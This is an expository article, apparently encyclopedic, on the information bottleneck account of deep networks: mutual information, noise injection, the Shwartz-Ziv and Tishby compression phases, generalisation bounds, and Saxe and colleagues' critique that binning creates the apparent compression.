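# The information bottleneck and noise injection as accounts of deep representations

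## Mutual information, layers and noise

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for summarising one quantity while keeping what it reveals about another. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed it as a general tool for signal processing and learning. From 2015 Naftali Tishby and others applied it to deep neural networks, the layered systems behind most current machine learning. They argued that a deep network learns by keeping the part of its input that bears on the right answer and discarding the rest. Noise injection means adding random values to the signals inside a network, or multiplying those signals by random values. Because noise limits how much information a signal can carry, researchers have used it to measure the supposed discarding and to force it. They have also used it for purposes that need no information theory,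 such as making a network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

### A layer as a random variable

A deep network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, through a sequence of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. Two of these functions recur throughout the literature on the bottleneck. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^−z)/(e^z + e^−z), runs from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. A tanh neuron with a large positive or negative sum is called saturated, because its activation is near a limit and hardly responds to further change in the sum. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, with no upper limit.

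Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on a set of labelled examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly uses a small random batch of examples to estimate which change in the weights would reduce the error (the gradient), then makes a small step in that direction. A network overfits when it fits chance features of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. Generalisation is its performance on data not used in training.

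Let X be the input, Y the correct label, and T the vector of activations of one hidden layer, that is, a layer between input and output. T is the layer's representation of the input. In an ordinary network X fully determines T, but T is still a random variable when X is drawn at random. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treat each layer as a single variable and describe it by an encoder, the distribution P(T|X), and a decoder, P(Y|T). For each X, the encoder puts all its probability on a single T unless the network has noise, which spreads the probability over a range of values.

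### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain X is. Shannon (1948) introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. Suppose X is one of the eight three-bit patterns from 000 to 111, all equally likely. Then H(X) = 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the pattern. Let the label Y be the first bit, so that H(Y) = 1 bit.

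Mutual information is the drop in entropy that an observation brings: I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), where H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once T is known. Lecture notes from Stanford University gloss it as how helpful one variable is at reducing uncertainty in the other. It is symmetric, and it equals zero only when the two variables are independent. For the eight patterns, here are five things that a layer might do:

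| What the layer keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pattern | 3 | 1 |
| The first bit | 1 | 1 |
| The last two bits | 2 | 0 |
| The first bit, flipped at random one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Nothing (a constant) | 0 | 0 |

A layer that keeps the whole pattern and a layer that keeps only the first bit are equally informative about the label, but the first layer carries two extra bits. A layer that keeps only the last two bits also compresses the input, reducing I(X;T) from 3 to 2, but it is useless for predicting the label. A low I(X;T) is therefore not a merit by itself, because it also matters which information the layer dropped. The layer with the random flip is the only noisy one in the table. Its value is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in ten. That entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the value is about 0.53 bits.

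Mutual information does not measure how hard it is to extract one variable from another, and this limitation shapes much of the later dispute. It does not change under any one-to-one recoding of either variable. A layer could scramble the eight patterns into eight arbitrary codes and still have I(X;T) = 3 and I(T;Y) = 1, although the label might now be much harder for later layers to extract. It also does not reflect the complexity of the labelling rule. If Y is the parity of the three bits (whether the number of ones is odd) instead of the first bit, I(X;Y) is still exactly 1.

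Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby regard this insensitivity as a problem for any attempt to understand learning through information alone, and they propose adding a little noise to the patterns. The eight-pattern case shows why this helps. If each of the three input bits is flipped independently with probability 0.1, the corrupted pattern gives 0.53 bits of information about the original label when that label is the first bit. When the label is the parity, the information falls to about 0.20 bits, because any odd number of flips changes the parity. Noise therefore restores a difference between an easy rule and a fragile one, but the result now depends on the kind and amount of noise, which must be justified.

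### Why later layers cannot gain information

If T₁ is the first hidden layer and T₂ takes its values from T₁ alone, perhaps with fresh noise added, then T₂ can hold no information about X that T₁ lacked. This is the data processing inequality. Along a stack of k layers it gives two chains:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;T_k)

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(T_k;Y)

The second chain is consistent with the answer being easy to read from the last layers of a trained classifier. The raw photograph already contains all the information the network will ever have about the label, and the layers only rearrange that information into a usable form and may lose some of it.

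For a layer without noise, the rule simplifies to I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y), with equality when f is one-to-one. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list this among the basic properties of mutual information. Tanh is one-to-one, so even a saturated tanh neuron gives different activations for different sums, though they may differ only in the tenth decimal place. In exact arithmetic, tanh therefore loses no information. ReLU can lose information because it sends all negative sums to zero, though in a wide layer other neurons may preserve what one neuron loses.

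### The bottleneck objective

The bottleneck objective puts a price on surplus information. It asks for the encoder P(T|X) that maximises

I(T;Y) − βI(X;T).

Here β is the cost, in bits about the label, of each bit kept about the input. A larger β means more compression.

Tishby and colleagues started from a problem in rate distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression. The theory finds the smallest number of bits that keeps distortion below a chosen level, but one must first choose a function to measure distortion, and that choice determines which features of the signal count. Their main example is speech. A transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave and loses nothing for a user who wants the words, but a user who wants to identify the speaker needs a different summary. They proposed defining relevance by a second variable, Y, and squeezing the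 information that X provides about Y through a limited set of codewords, the "bottleneck" of the title. They minimised I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), with β on the label term, so their β is the reciprocal of the one used here. Both conventions are in use, and *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) adopts one for the theory and the other for training networks.

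In the eight-pattern example, the objective is 1 − 3β for a layer that keeps the whole pattern, 1 − β for one that keeps only the first bit, and 0 for a constant layer. For any β between 0 and 1, keeping only the first bit is optimal. At β = 0, the objective doesn't penalize extra information, so keeping the whole pattern does equally well. Above β = 1, the constant layer is optimal, even though it discards all information about the label. This is true in any problem, because I(T;Y) never exceeds I(X;T) by the data processing inequality, so the objective cannot rise above zero.

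The first bit is a minimal sufficient statistic, the coarsest summary of X that retains all its information about Y. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, notes that most distributions have no exact summary of this kind. The bottleneck relaxes the idea by allowing the summary to be random and to keep only part of the information about Y.

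Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder. In the convention used here,

P(t|x) ∝ P(t) exp(−D[P(y|x) ‖ P(y|t)] / β),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. An input x goes mostly to codes t whose label distribution resembles its own, and inputs with identical label distributions get identical treatment however different they look. The measure of distortion that rate distortion theory had to assume comes out of the optimisation. The solution is implicit, because P(y|t) itself depends on the encoder, but for finite sets of inputs and labels one can alternate between the equations until they settle. That requires the full joint distribution of X and Y. For complicated distributions Goldfeld and Polyanskiy think that solving the problem seems impossible even numerically, so studies of realistic networks have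 to rely on approximations.

### The optimal curve and the information plane

An equivalent version of the problem minimises I(X;T) while requiring T to carry at least α bits about the label. Solving it for every α gives a curve in the information plane, which has I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. No representation can lie above this curve. A layer at one moment of training is a point in the plane, and it traces a path as training proceeds. Deeper layers lie below and to the left of earlier ones, or at the same point. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby inferred from such paths that training has an early fitting phase and a long later compression phase.

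The curve usually shows diminishing returns. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy work through the case in which X and Y are jointly Gaussian, which has an exact formula. If X and Y are single numbers and knowing Y leaves a tenth of the variance of X unexplained, X contains 1.66 bits of information about the label Y. By their formula, the first bit kept about X yields 0.81 bits about Y, the second adds 0.53, and the third adds 0.23. The slope of the curve at each point is the β for which that point is optimal. The optimal representation in this case is a scaled copy of X with Gaussian noise added, and once β reaches 0.9, only the noise is left.

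For the eight patterns, the curve is instead a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then flat out to (3, 1). The layer with the randomly flipped first bit lies on the sloping part, where every point is equally good at β = 1. The curve has a corner at (1, 1) because each pattern completely determines its label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby limit their analysis to labels that retain some randomness given the input, for which the curve bends smoothly and each β has one optimal point. This excludes many standard classification datasets, which attach exactly one label to each image.

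### What noise does to information

Activations are real numbers, and the continuous counterpart of entropy, differential entropy, can be negative and changes when the variable is rescaled. Mutual information is still never negative and still unchanged by one-to-one recoding, as Scarlett (2023) explains in *Continuous-Alphabet Channels*. In the final instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon reached the continuous case by dividing the continuum into small regions, calculating as if the values were discrete, and then shrinking the regions. Studies of networks also treat values as discrete when they round activations into intervals, but they have to stop at some interval width.

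Let S be one neuron's activation before noise, distributed over inputs as a Gaussian with variance 1. Let T = S + Z, where Z is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Once S is known, the only uncertainty left in T is the noise, so I(S;T) = h(T) − h(Z), with h for differential entropy. A Gaussian of variance v has h = ½ log₂(2πev), and independent variances add, so T has variance 1 + σ². Subtracting,

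I(S;T) = ½ log₂(1 + σ²) − ½ log₂(σ²) = ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²).

At σ = 1, where noise and signal are equally large, this is 0.5 bits. At σ = 0.1 it is 3.3 bits, and at σ = 0.01 it is 6.6. Each tenfold cut in the noise adds about 3.3 bits, without limit as σ goes to zero. Xie's *Gaussian Channel* offers an intuition: the most that a noisy channel can carry is the logarithm of the number of inputs a receiver can tell apart. Noise of 0.1 leaves roughly ten distinguishable levels, noise of 0.01 leaves roughly a hundred, and zero noise leaves infinitely many. The awkward result is that a deterministic network, one that always gives the same activations for the same input, can have infinite I(X;T) when its inputs are continuous.

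The formula gives an upper bound for signals with the same variance but other distributions. A signal that takes only the values −1 and 1 carries at most one bit, however small σ becomes. Likewise, I(X;T) for the eight patterns cannot exceed 3 bits.

For signals of any other variance P, the 1/σ² in the formula becomes P/σ², so only the ratio of signal variance to noise variance matters. Doubling the activations has the same effect as halving σ. The architecture of a ReLU network doesn't limit how large activations can grow, whereas tanh keeps them between −1 and 1. A value of σ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations.

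### Where noise enters, and when

Noise can enter a network at its inputs, activations, weights or gradients. Noise on the inputs corrupts X before the first layer, so by the data processing inequality no layer can carry more information about the clean input than the corrupted copy does. Noise on the activations acts at chosen layers and may be additive, as in the Gaussian example, or multiplicative, as in dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Noise on the weights disturbs many activations at once in a correlated way. Redrawing the weight noise for every input makes T random given X, whereas drawing it once and keeping it fixed produces another deterministic network.

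Gradient noise arises in ordinary training because a small batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient for the whole training set. It affects which weights training arrives at, but it is gone once training stops, and the finished network always gives the same activations for the same input. Anyone who argues that gradient noise makes a network compress therefore has to explain how random steps in the weights lead to a loss of information about X.

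The effect of noise depends on when it is added as well as where. Noise added only in training changes what the network learns, but users then run a deterministic network. Noise added at inference changes how the trained network processes each new input. If the network trained without noise, adding it at inference can serve as a probe, because the damage from noise at a given place indicates how much the output depends on the activations there. A network with noise at both stages has learned to work with the noise it will have in use, and a finite I(X;T) calculated with that noise is a property of the network as it runs. If the noise was present only in training or only in the calculation, that value is a property of a noisier version of the network, and applying it to the network in use requires a separate argument.

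## The view that networks generalise by compressing their inputs

A network with enough weights can fit its training examples by memorising them, yet large networks often do well on new examples. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) explained this by compression. In their account, the goal of supervised learning is to find an approximate minimal sufficient statistic, and a deep network approaches it by having each layer compress the output of the layer before.

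The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes a way to evaluate individual layers. The usual measures of error apply only to a network's output, but one can measure how far any layer lies from the optimal curve in the information plane. Tishby and Zaslavsky also conjecture where on the curve the layers belong. As the objective puts more weight on compression, the optimal representation sometimes changes abruptly, for instance by merging two of its codes. They call these changes phase transitions. A single neuron can only separate its inputs with a flat boundary, which is the best possible boundary when the inputs are independent of each other given the label. They argue that the correlations that break this independence also determine where the phase transitions lie. Each layer should therefore sit just past a transition, and the data alone would determine how many layers a network needs.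 They add that getting close to the optimal curve requires random maps between the layers, which ordinary networks do not have.

### Two phases in a twelve-input network

Two years later Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tried the idea on a problem small enough to enumerate every input. Each input had 12 binary values, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label depended on a function of the pattern that doesn't change when the sphere rotates. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, so a layer could keep only the group, which takes at most 6 of the 12 bits, and lose no information about the label. They passed the function's output through a steep sigmoid (an S-shaped function from 0 to 1) and used the result as the probability that the label is 1, so that the pattern would not fully determine the label. Because the sigmoid was steep,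 I(X;Y) stayed at about 0.99 bits.

The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh neurons. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained them by stochastic gradient descent, with no added penalty on complexity, from 50 random initialisations, each with its own random training sample. To get finite information values, they divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded the combination of bins for each input pattern. The 12-neuron layer has 30¹² possible combinations, far more than enough to separate all 4,096 patterns, while the 2-neuron layer has only 900. In this estimate, I(X;T) falls when patterns that had different combinations come to share one. The calculation covered all the patterns, so I(T;Y) reflects performance on the whole problem, not just the training sample.

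When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks on 85% of the patterns, every layer's information about the label rose during a fitting phase of about 350 epochs (passes through the training set). The estimate of I(X;T), a layer's information about the input, then fell while label information mostly kept rising. This compression phase lasted for the rest of training, which ran for up to 10,000 epochs. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended at nearby points. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believe that the compression is "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

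When the networks were trained on only 5% of the patterns, the fitting phase looked much the same, but the compression phase then markedly reduced the layers' information about the labels. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute most of the resulting overfitting to compression. This result from the theory's founding experiment is an important qualification, because it means compression can worsen performance when a network has seen too few examples to separate relevant information from irrelevant information.

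They also claim that trained layers end on or very near the optimal curve. For each layer they took the decoder P(Y|T), calculated the encoder that the bottleneck equations give for it, and searched for the β that brought this encoder closest to the real one. Five layers landed close to the curve, and its slope at each point agreed with the fitted trade-off between compression and label information. This trade-off favoured compression more in deeper layers. Larger training samples pushed the deeper layers towards more label information. The middle layers also moved towards *higher* I(X;T), because more details of the input become relevant when there is enough data to learn from them.

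The last main claim is that adding hidden layers shortens training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 80% of the patterns. The network with one hidden layer still had not reached a good level of information about the labels after 10,000 epochs, while the output layer of the network with six had all the relevant information within 400. Making the layers wider did not help.

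### From noisy gradients to lost information

The training method does not reward a low I(X;T), so compression needs another explanation. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute it to the randomness of the batches, which makes the gradient vary from batch to batch around a mean. Early in training, in what they call the drift phase, the mean is much larger than the spread, so the weights move steadily in a direction that reduces the error. Once the error is small, the mean falls below the spread, and the weights move almost at random, constrained only where a step would raise the training error. This is the diffusion phase, and it began at about the same epoch as the compression.

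A random walk under a constraint spreads out as far as the constraint permits. Over time, the distribution of the weights therefore approaches the highest-entropy distribution compatible with a low training error. According to Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, this maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once T is known. Since H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) must fall.

The argument is weakest in its step from the weights to H(X|T). The entropy in the diffusion argument describes how the weights vary over many possible training runs, whereas H(X|T) describes how one network, with one set of weights, treats different inputs. The paper does not derive a connection between them and leaves the rigorous analysis to later work. Its evidence is that the switch to diffusion and the compression happen together, both in this problem and in a second one with a different labelling rule. For MNIST,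 a standard set of handwritten digits, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured only the gradients, found the same switch, and took that as sufficient reason to expect compression. Later experiments with ReLU networks, and with full-batch training that has no batch noise, challenged both the generality of the compression and this account of its cause.

The benefit of depth is supposed to follow from the same mechanism. In simple diffusion, entropy grows with the logarithm of time, so compressing by an amount ΔI takes a time of order exp(ΔI). If K layers each compress the already compressed output of the layer before, the total time is a sum of exponentials instead of the exponential of a sum:

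exp(ΔI₁ + … + ΔI_K) ≫ exp(ΔI₁) + … + exp(ΔI_K).

Six units of compression in a single layer would take e⁶ ≈ 403 units of time, but six layers doing one unit each would take about 16. The measured speed-up does not fit this diffusion argument very well. The six-layer network had its full label information at the output by epoch 400, just after a similar network started to diffuse, so most of the gain must have come during fitting, which the argument does not cover.

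Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also have a section headed "The crucial role of noise", where "noise" means randomness in the labelling rule. Without this randomness, mutual information does not reflect how complicated the rule is, as the eight-pattern example showed. Gradient noise is separate, and in their theory it produces the compression. They say that networks with a single layer do not generalise through noise in this way.

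They also call the interpretation of a single neuron or weight "practically meaningless", because diffusion leaves the weights largely random and a huge number of different networks perform almost equally well. This reasoning supports only the narrower claim that, if every training run gives different weights, what someone learns about a neuron in one network will not carry over to the neuron in the same position in another. Each neuron may still have a definite role in its own network.

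### Why fewer bits should mean fewer errors

Even if networks compress their inputs, we need a further argument to show that compression helps them generalise. Suppose a layer sorts inputs into K cells and the rest of the network labels each cell. With few cells, each contains many training examples, and the most common label in a cell is probably right for new inputs that fall into it. If there are as many cells as possible inputs, most cells contain no training examples, and the network can only guess their labels.

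Tishby and Zaslavsky made this precise with a theorem by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, which states that the label information estimated from m examples differs from the true label information by at most order K|Y|/√m, where K is the number of codes and |Y| is the number of labels. They then replaced K with 2^I(X;T), the effective number of codes, and concluded: "Compression is thus necessary for generalization." That conclusion is too strong, because an upper bound on the error that falls with compression shows, at best, that compression is sufficient, not that a network which keeps more information must do badly.

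A later manuscript by Shwartz-Ziv and co-authors (2019) gives a bound on the error itself. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, restate it as a conjecture, because they consider its proof incomplete. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most

√( (2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

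With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.23 when the layer keeps 10 bits and 0.11 when it keeps 8. Removing one bit lowers the bound about as much as doubling the training set. From 14.3 bits upwards, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the maximum possible error rate.

Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, explain where the exponential comes from. An input with very many parts, such as the patches of an image, is almost always one of roughly 2^H(X) "typical" patterns, all about equally likely. A layer groups these patterns into about 2^I(X;T) cells. With two possible labels per cell, there are 2 to the power 2^I(X;T) possible labelling rules for the rest of the network. A textbook result for a choice among N rules limits the gap to √((ln N + ln(2/δ))/2m), and rounding ln N up to 2^I(X;T) gives the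 bound.

If I(X;T) is infinite, as it is for a deterministic tanh network with continuous inputs, the bound on the error is also infinite and therefore uninformative. A finite set of inputs makes I(X;T) finite, but the bound can still be uninformative. If the layer gives each of the 4,096 patterns its own activations, I(X;T) is exactly 12 bits before training, after training, and after training on random labels, so the bound is the same in all three cases. Binning gives a lower value, but that value applies to a network with rounded activations, so using it requires showing that the rounded network's error is close to that of the network in use.

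The appeal to typical patterns also fails. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe an input that is one fixed pattern 99% of the time and otherwise one of more than 2⁹⁰ equally rare patterns. Its entropy is 1 bit, so by the counting argument it has two effective patterns. But to get the error below half a percent with no further assumptions, a learner would have to see about half of the rare patterns. They prove that, for a representation with entropy H and a permitted gap of ε, about 2^(6H/ε)/ε² examples are enough and some problems need about 2^((H−1)/ε). At H = 2 and ε = 0.01, the second figure is 2¹⁰⁰. Splitting the input into many independent parts does not help, because inputs become reliably typical only as H(X) goes to infinity, and the bound then goes to infinity too.

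### The encoder that memorises

The most damaging objection is that the counting argument treats the cells as fixed before the training sample is drawn, whereas in a deep network the same sample trains both the encoder and the later layers. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an encoder that looks up each training input and outputs its label, 0 or 1, and outputs an arbitrary 0 or 1 for any other input. The representation carries at most 1 bit, retains all the label information in the training set, and solves the bottleneck problem on that set perfectly. With 10,000 examples, the bound implies that its error on new data should exceed its training error by less than 0.02, but the actual gap is 0.5 if the labels are balanced and the arbitrary outputs are coin flips.

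Measuring I(X;T) more accurately would not help, because the representation really is compressed. The overfitting occurred in the choice of encoder, which I(X;T) does not measure. Earlier theorems that allowed for a learned encoder avoid the contradiction, but they require very large samples. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that these theorems contain a constant at least as large as the number of possible inputs, and that the required sample grows with the square of that constant. For the 12-input problem, this would mean more than 16 million examples to learn about 4,096 patterns, so the learner would have seen every pattern many times and would not need to generalise.

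Kawaguchi and colleagues repair the argument in two steps. They first keep the encoder fixed and show that, for large m, the gap is roughly of order

√( (I(X;T|Y) + 1) / m ).

I(X;T|Y) is the information that the layer holds about the input beyond what it holds about the label, and it equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y). In the eight-pattern example, it is 2 bits for a layer that keeps the whole pattern and zero for one that keeps only the first bit. This is a better target than I(X;T), which cannot reach zero without destroying the label information. The dependence is also linear instead of exponential. The proof limits how far the observed frequencies in the cells can stray from the true ones, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells, instead of counting every possible labelling of the cells. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 surplus bits, the leading term is about 0.26 before constants,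 whereas the exponential bound stopped being informative at 14.3 bits. The result applies unchanged when the encoder was trained on other data, such as when someone trains only the last layers of a pretrained network.

For an encoder trained on the same sample, their main theorem adds a term. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most of order

√( (I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) / m ),

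where φ is the trained encoder and S is the training set, treated as random. I(φ;S) measures how much the encoder reveals about the particular sample that produced it. It is zero if training would give the same encoder whatever the sample. The proof collects the encoders that the training method is likely to produce, of which there are about 2^I(φ;S), and requires the fixed-encoder result to hold for all of them at once. Dividing the permitted failure probability δ among that many encoders puts I(φ;S) under the square root. An encoder that memorises 10,000 coin-flip labels reveals about 10,000 bits about its sample, which brings the leading term to order 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for the memorising encoder, as it should.

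The bound uses whichever layer gives the lowest value. Deeper layers usually have a lower I(X;T|Y), because they retain less information about the input, but they raise I(φ;S), because the encoder includes more trained weights. At the output layer, the encoder is the whole network and only I(φ;S) remains, so the bound reduces to an older kind based on how much information the whole model retains about its training data.

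The theorem assumes a bounded loss and a finite set of inputs and encoders, which Kawaguchi and colleagues justify by the finite precision of computers. For continuous inputs, they prove a version with binned activations that adds twice the largest change in loss that the binning can cause. Wider bins reduce the information but increase this added term, so they do not necessarily tighten the bound. Similarly, noise at inference can lower I(X;T|Y), but the bound also contains a term that grows with H(T|X,Y), the randomness that noise adds to the representation. This term is zero for a deterministic network. Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one.

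### Bounds since 2023

Papers that apply the theory do not always address both terms. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025), on robots that learn by imitation, cites the 2019 bound and the 2023 theorem to argue that minimising the information between observation and representation improves generalisation. Of the two results, only the 2023 theorem covers an encoder trained on the demonstrations themselves, and lowering its first term helps only if the second does not rise by as much. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) extends the theorem to reasoning in language models and uses a separate lemma to limit the encoder term.

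I(φ;S) is difficult to estimate because it depends on how the encoder would vary across many training sets, and normally only one is available. *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring* (2025) makes this objection to complexity measures based on a model's parameters, because a single training run cannot give a statistically reliable estimate. It instead bounds the error by the average number of bits needed to encode the representation under a chosen prior distribution. This number can be estimated from each batch and penalised during training. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, objects that mutual information is hard to estimate in high-dimensional representations. Qi's bounds still include the information that a network loses in irreversible operations, but combine it with the largest possible loss and a generalised conditional entropy that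 relates features to labels.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study the compression of a network's weights rather than its representations. They use minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. They show that the encoder term of the 2023 theorem is at most the number of bits needed to write down the network's parameters, so a network with a short description also has a small encoder term.

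One can estimate the description length of a network's trained parameters by splitting the training set into blocks, training on the first blocks, and recording how many bits it takes to encode the next block's labels using the model's predictions. That block is then added to the training data, and the process repeats. The prequential regret is the total number of bits recorded minus the bits the final network needs to encode all the training labels. Its expected value is at least the description length of the trained parameters, under a condition that cannot be checked directly. The condition fails for networks that underfit and for those that memorise strongly.

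Yang and colleagues derive a guarantee on test error from the regret, but it allows a test error of 100%, however small the regret. Their proof has to encode which of the m + n examples are the m training examples, and this encoding is too long. If a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong, the probability that a random split would separate the examples this way is 1 divided by the number of possible splits. The theorem rules out only outcomes less probable than a threshold, and the threshold is always smaller than that probability, so it does not rule out this one.

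Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test loss and training loss. For the sum in the 2023 theorem, the correlation was 0.84, a figure Yang and colleagues took from the earlier paper. They also trained 99 networks on the harder CIFAR-100 and again found correlations of 0.9 or more. It is doubtful how much these results have to do with compression. Each block is new data for the model that encodes it, so the regret is in effect a running total of losses on unseen examples minus the final loss on the training set. Such a quantity should follow the generalisation gap whether or not description length explains that gap.

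## The view that the compression comes from how it is measured

The theorems that link compression to generalisation require a value of I(X;T). Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argue that this value is uninformative in ordinary networks, and that the compression Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted came from the bins they used to get finite numbers. Saxe and colleagues find that none of the theory's three main claims, about the two phases, the benefit for generalisation and the role of random gradients, holds in general. In the abstract of the 2018 conference version, they attributed the paths in the information plane mainly to the choice of nonlinear function. In 2019 they kept that finding but added that the claims "reflect assumptions made to compute a finite mutual information metric".

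### An infinite quantity

Let X be continuous, and let h be a neuron's activation, an exact function of X. Then

I(X;h) = H(h) − H(h|X),

where H stands for differential entropy. A variable spread evenly over an interval of width ε has differential entropy log₂ ε, which falls without limit as the interval shrinks. For a given X, h is a single point, so H(h|X) = −∞ and I(X;h) = +∞.

Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, a review of the field, that this result covers tanh and several other common functions. Many studies instead treat the dataset as the complete set of possible inputs. With almost any choice of weights, I(X;T) then equals the logarithm of the number of examples, which is 12 bits for the 12-input problem and 13.3 bits for the 10,000 test images of MNIST. In exact arithmetic, I(X;T) for a tanh network is therefore either infinite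 or constant, so it cannot fall during training.

Saxe and colleagues checked this by repeating the calculation at the computer's full precision. The estimate stayed at 12 bits in most layers. It fell only in the last and smallest tanh layers, near the end of training, when activations came so close to their limits that the computer rounded them to the same value.

Getting a finite value that changes requires calculating the mutual information as if the network rounded its activations or added noise to them. These networks do neither, in training or in use, so nothing about them determines how coarse the rounding or how strong the noise should be.

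Assumed noise also breaks the data processing inequality. If the layers really added noise, the noise from one layer would pass into the next, which could not recover the information the noise had destroyed. Noise that exists only in the calculation is added separately at each layer and is not passed on. Suppose one neuron passes on a standard normal input unchanged, and the next multiplies it by 10. With assumed noise of σ = 1 at both, the first neuron carries 0.5 bits about the input and the second carries 3.3 bits, although the second neuron's only input is the first neuron's output.

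### One tanh neuron and thirty bins

Saxe and colleagues use a single neuron to show how binning can produce both phases. The input X is a standard normal variable, w is a weight, and the activation is h = tanh(wX). Thirty equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1, and T is the bin that contains h. Because X determines the bin, I(X;T) is the entropy of the bins, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The probability of the bin with edges bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ is

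pᵢ = Φ(artanh(bᵢ₊₁)/w) − Φ(artanh(bᵢ)/w),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results for four weights. The last column is the same calculation for a ReLU neuron, with bins of the same width (1/15) continued upwards as far as necessary.

| w | tanh, I(X;T) in bits | tanh, inputs in the two outermost bins | ReLU, I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
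| 0.1 | 2.64 | 0% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.88 | 9% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 87% | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 99% | 6.8 |

At w = 0.1, about 95% of the activations lie between −0.2 and 0.2, an interval that spans only six bins. At w = 1, they fill the range almost evenly, and the information is close to its maximum of log₂ 30 ≈ 4.91 bits. As w grows further, the neuron saturates for more inputs. In the limit, T depends only on the sign of X, so the information falls to 1 bit.

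A ReLU neuron behaves differently because it flattens out on one side only. Half of the inputs are negative and give zero whatever the weight. The positive half spreads over more bins as w increases, so the measured information never falls. At large weights, each doubling of w adds about half a bit.

Weights usually grow during training. A tanh network with small weights computes a nearly linear function, so its weights must grow before it can solve a nonlinear problem. Saxe and colleagues observed this growth in their networks and found that the last three tanh layers ended with most activations in the top and bottom bins. A neuron whose weight starts small and ends large would first gain measured information and then lose it, which looks like a fitting phase followed by compression.

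A different choice of bins removes the effect. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bin edges evenly in wX instead of in tanh(wX), so the bins were packed tightly near activations of −1 and 1. Measured information in the single neuron then kept rising with w. The tanh network on the 12-input problem, trained exactly as before, no longer compressed in most layers. This is their strongest evidence, because only the analysis changed. One can defend the original bins by arguing that the next layer hardly responds to differences in the tenth decimal place, but binning then measures how closely activations cluster, not how much information they carry.

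### Compression and generalisation come apart

Saxe and colleagues began with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code and reproduced both phases on the 12-input problem. They then replaced tanh with ReLU. Since ReLU activations have no upper limit, they trained the network first, found its largest activation during training, and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. Measured I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer compressed, and its two neurons used a sigmoid, which saturates at both ends. The tanh and ReLU networks both did well on test data.

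They also trained larger networks on MNIST, with 1,024 neurons in the first hidden layer and 20 in each of the next three. Here they used a kernel density estimator, which calculated information as if every activation had Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1. The tanh network compressed, but the hidden layers of the ReLU network did not. The MNIST evidence is thin, because the calculation took so much computation that they could do only one training run.

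They also tested two other activation functions on the 12-input problem, averaging 50 runs for each. Softsign, x/(1+|x|), saturates at both ends but more slowly than tanh, and networks using it compressed modestly. Networks using softplus, ln(1+eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU, did not compress. A third estimator, based on the distances between neighbouring activations, gave the same contrast between tanh and ReLU.

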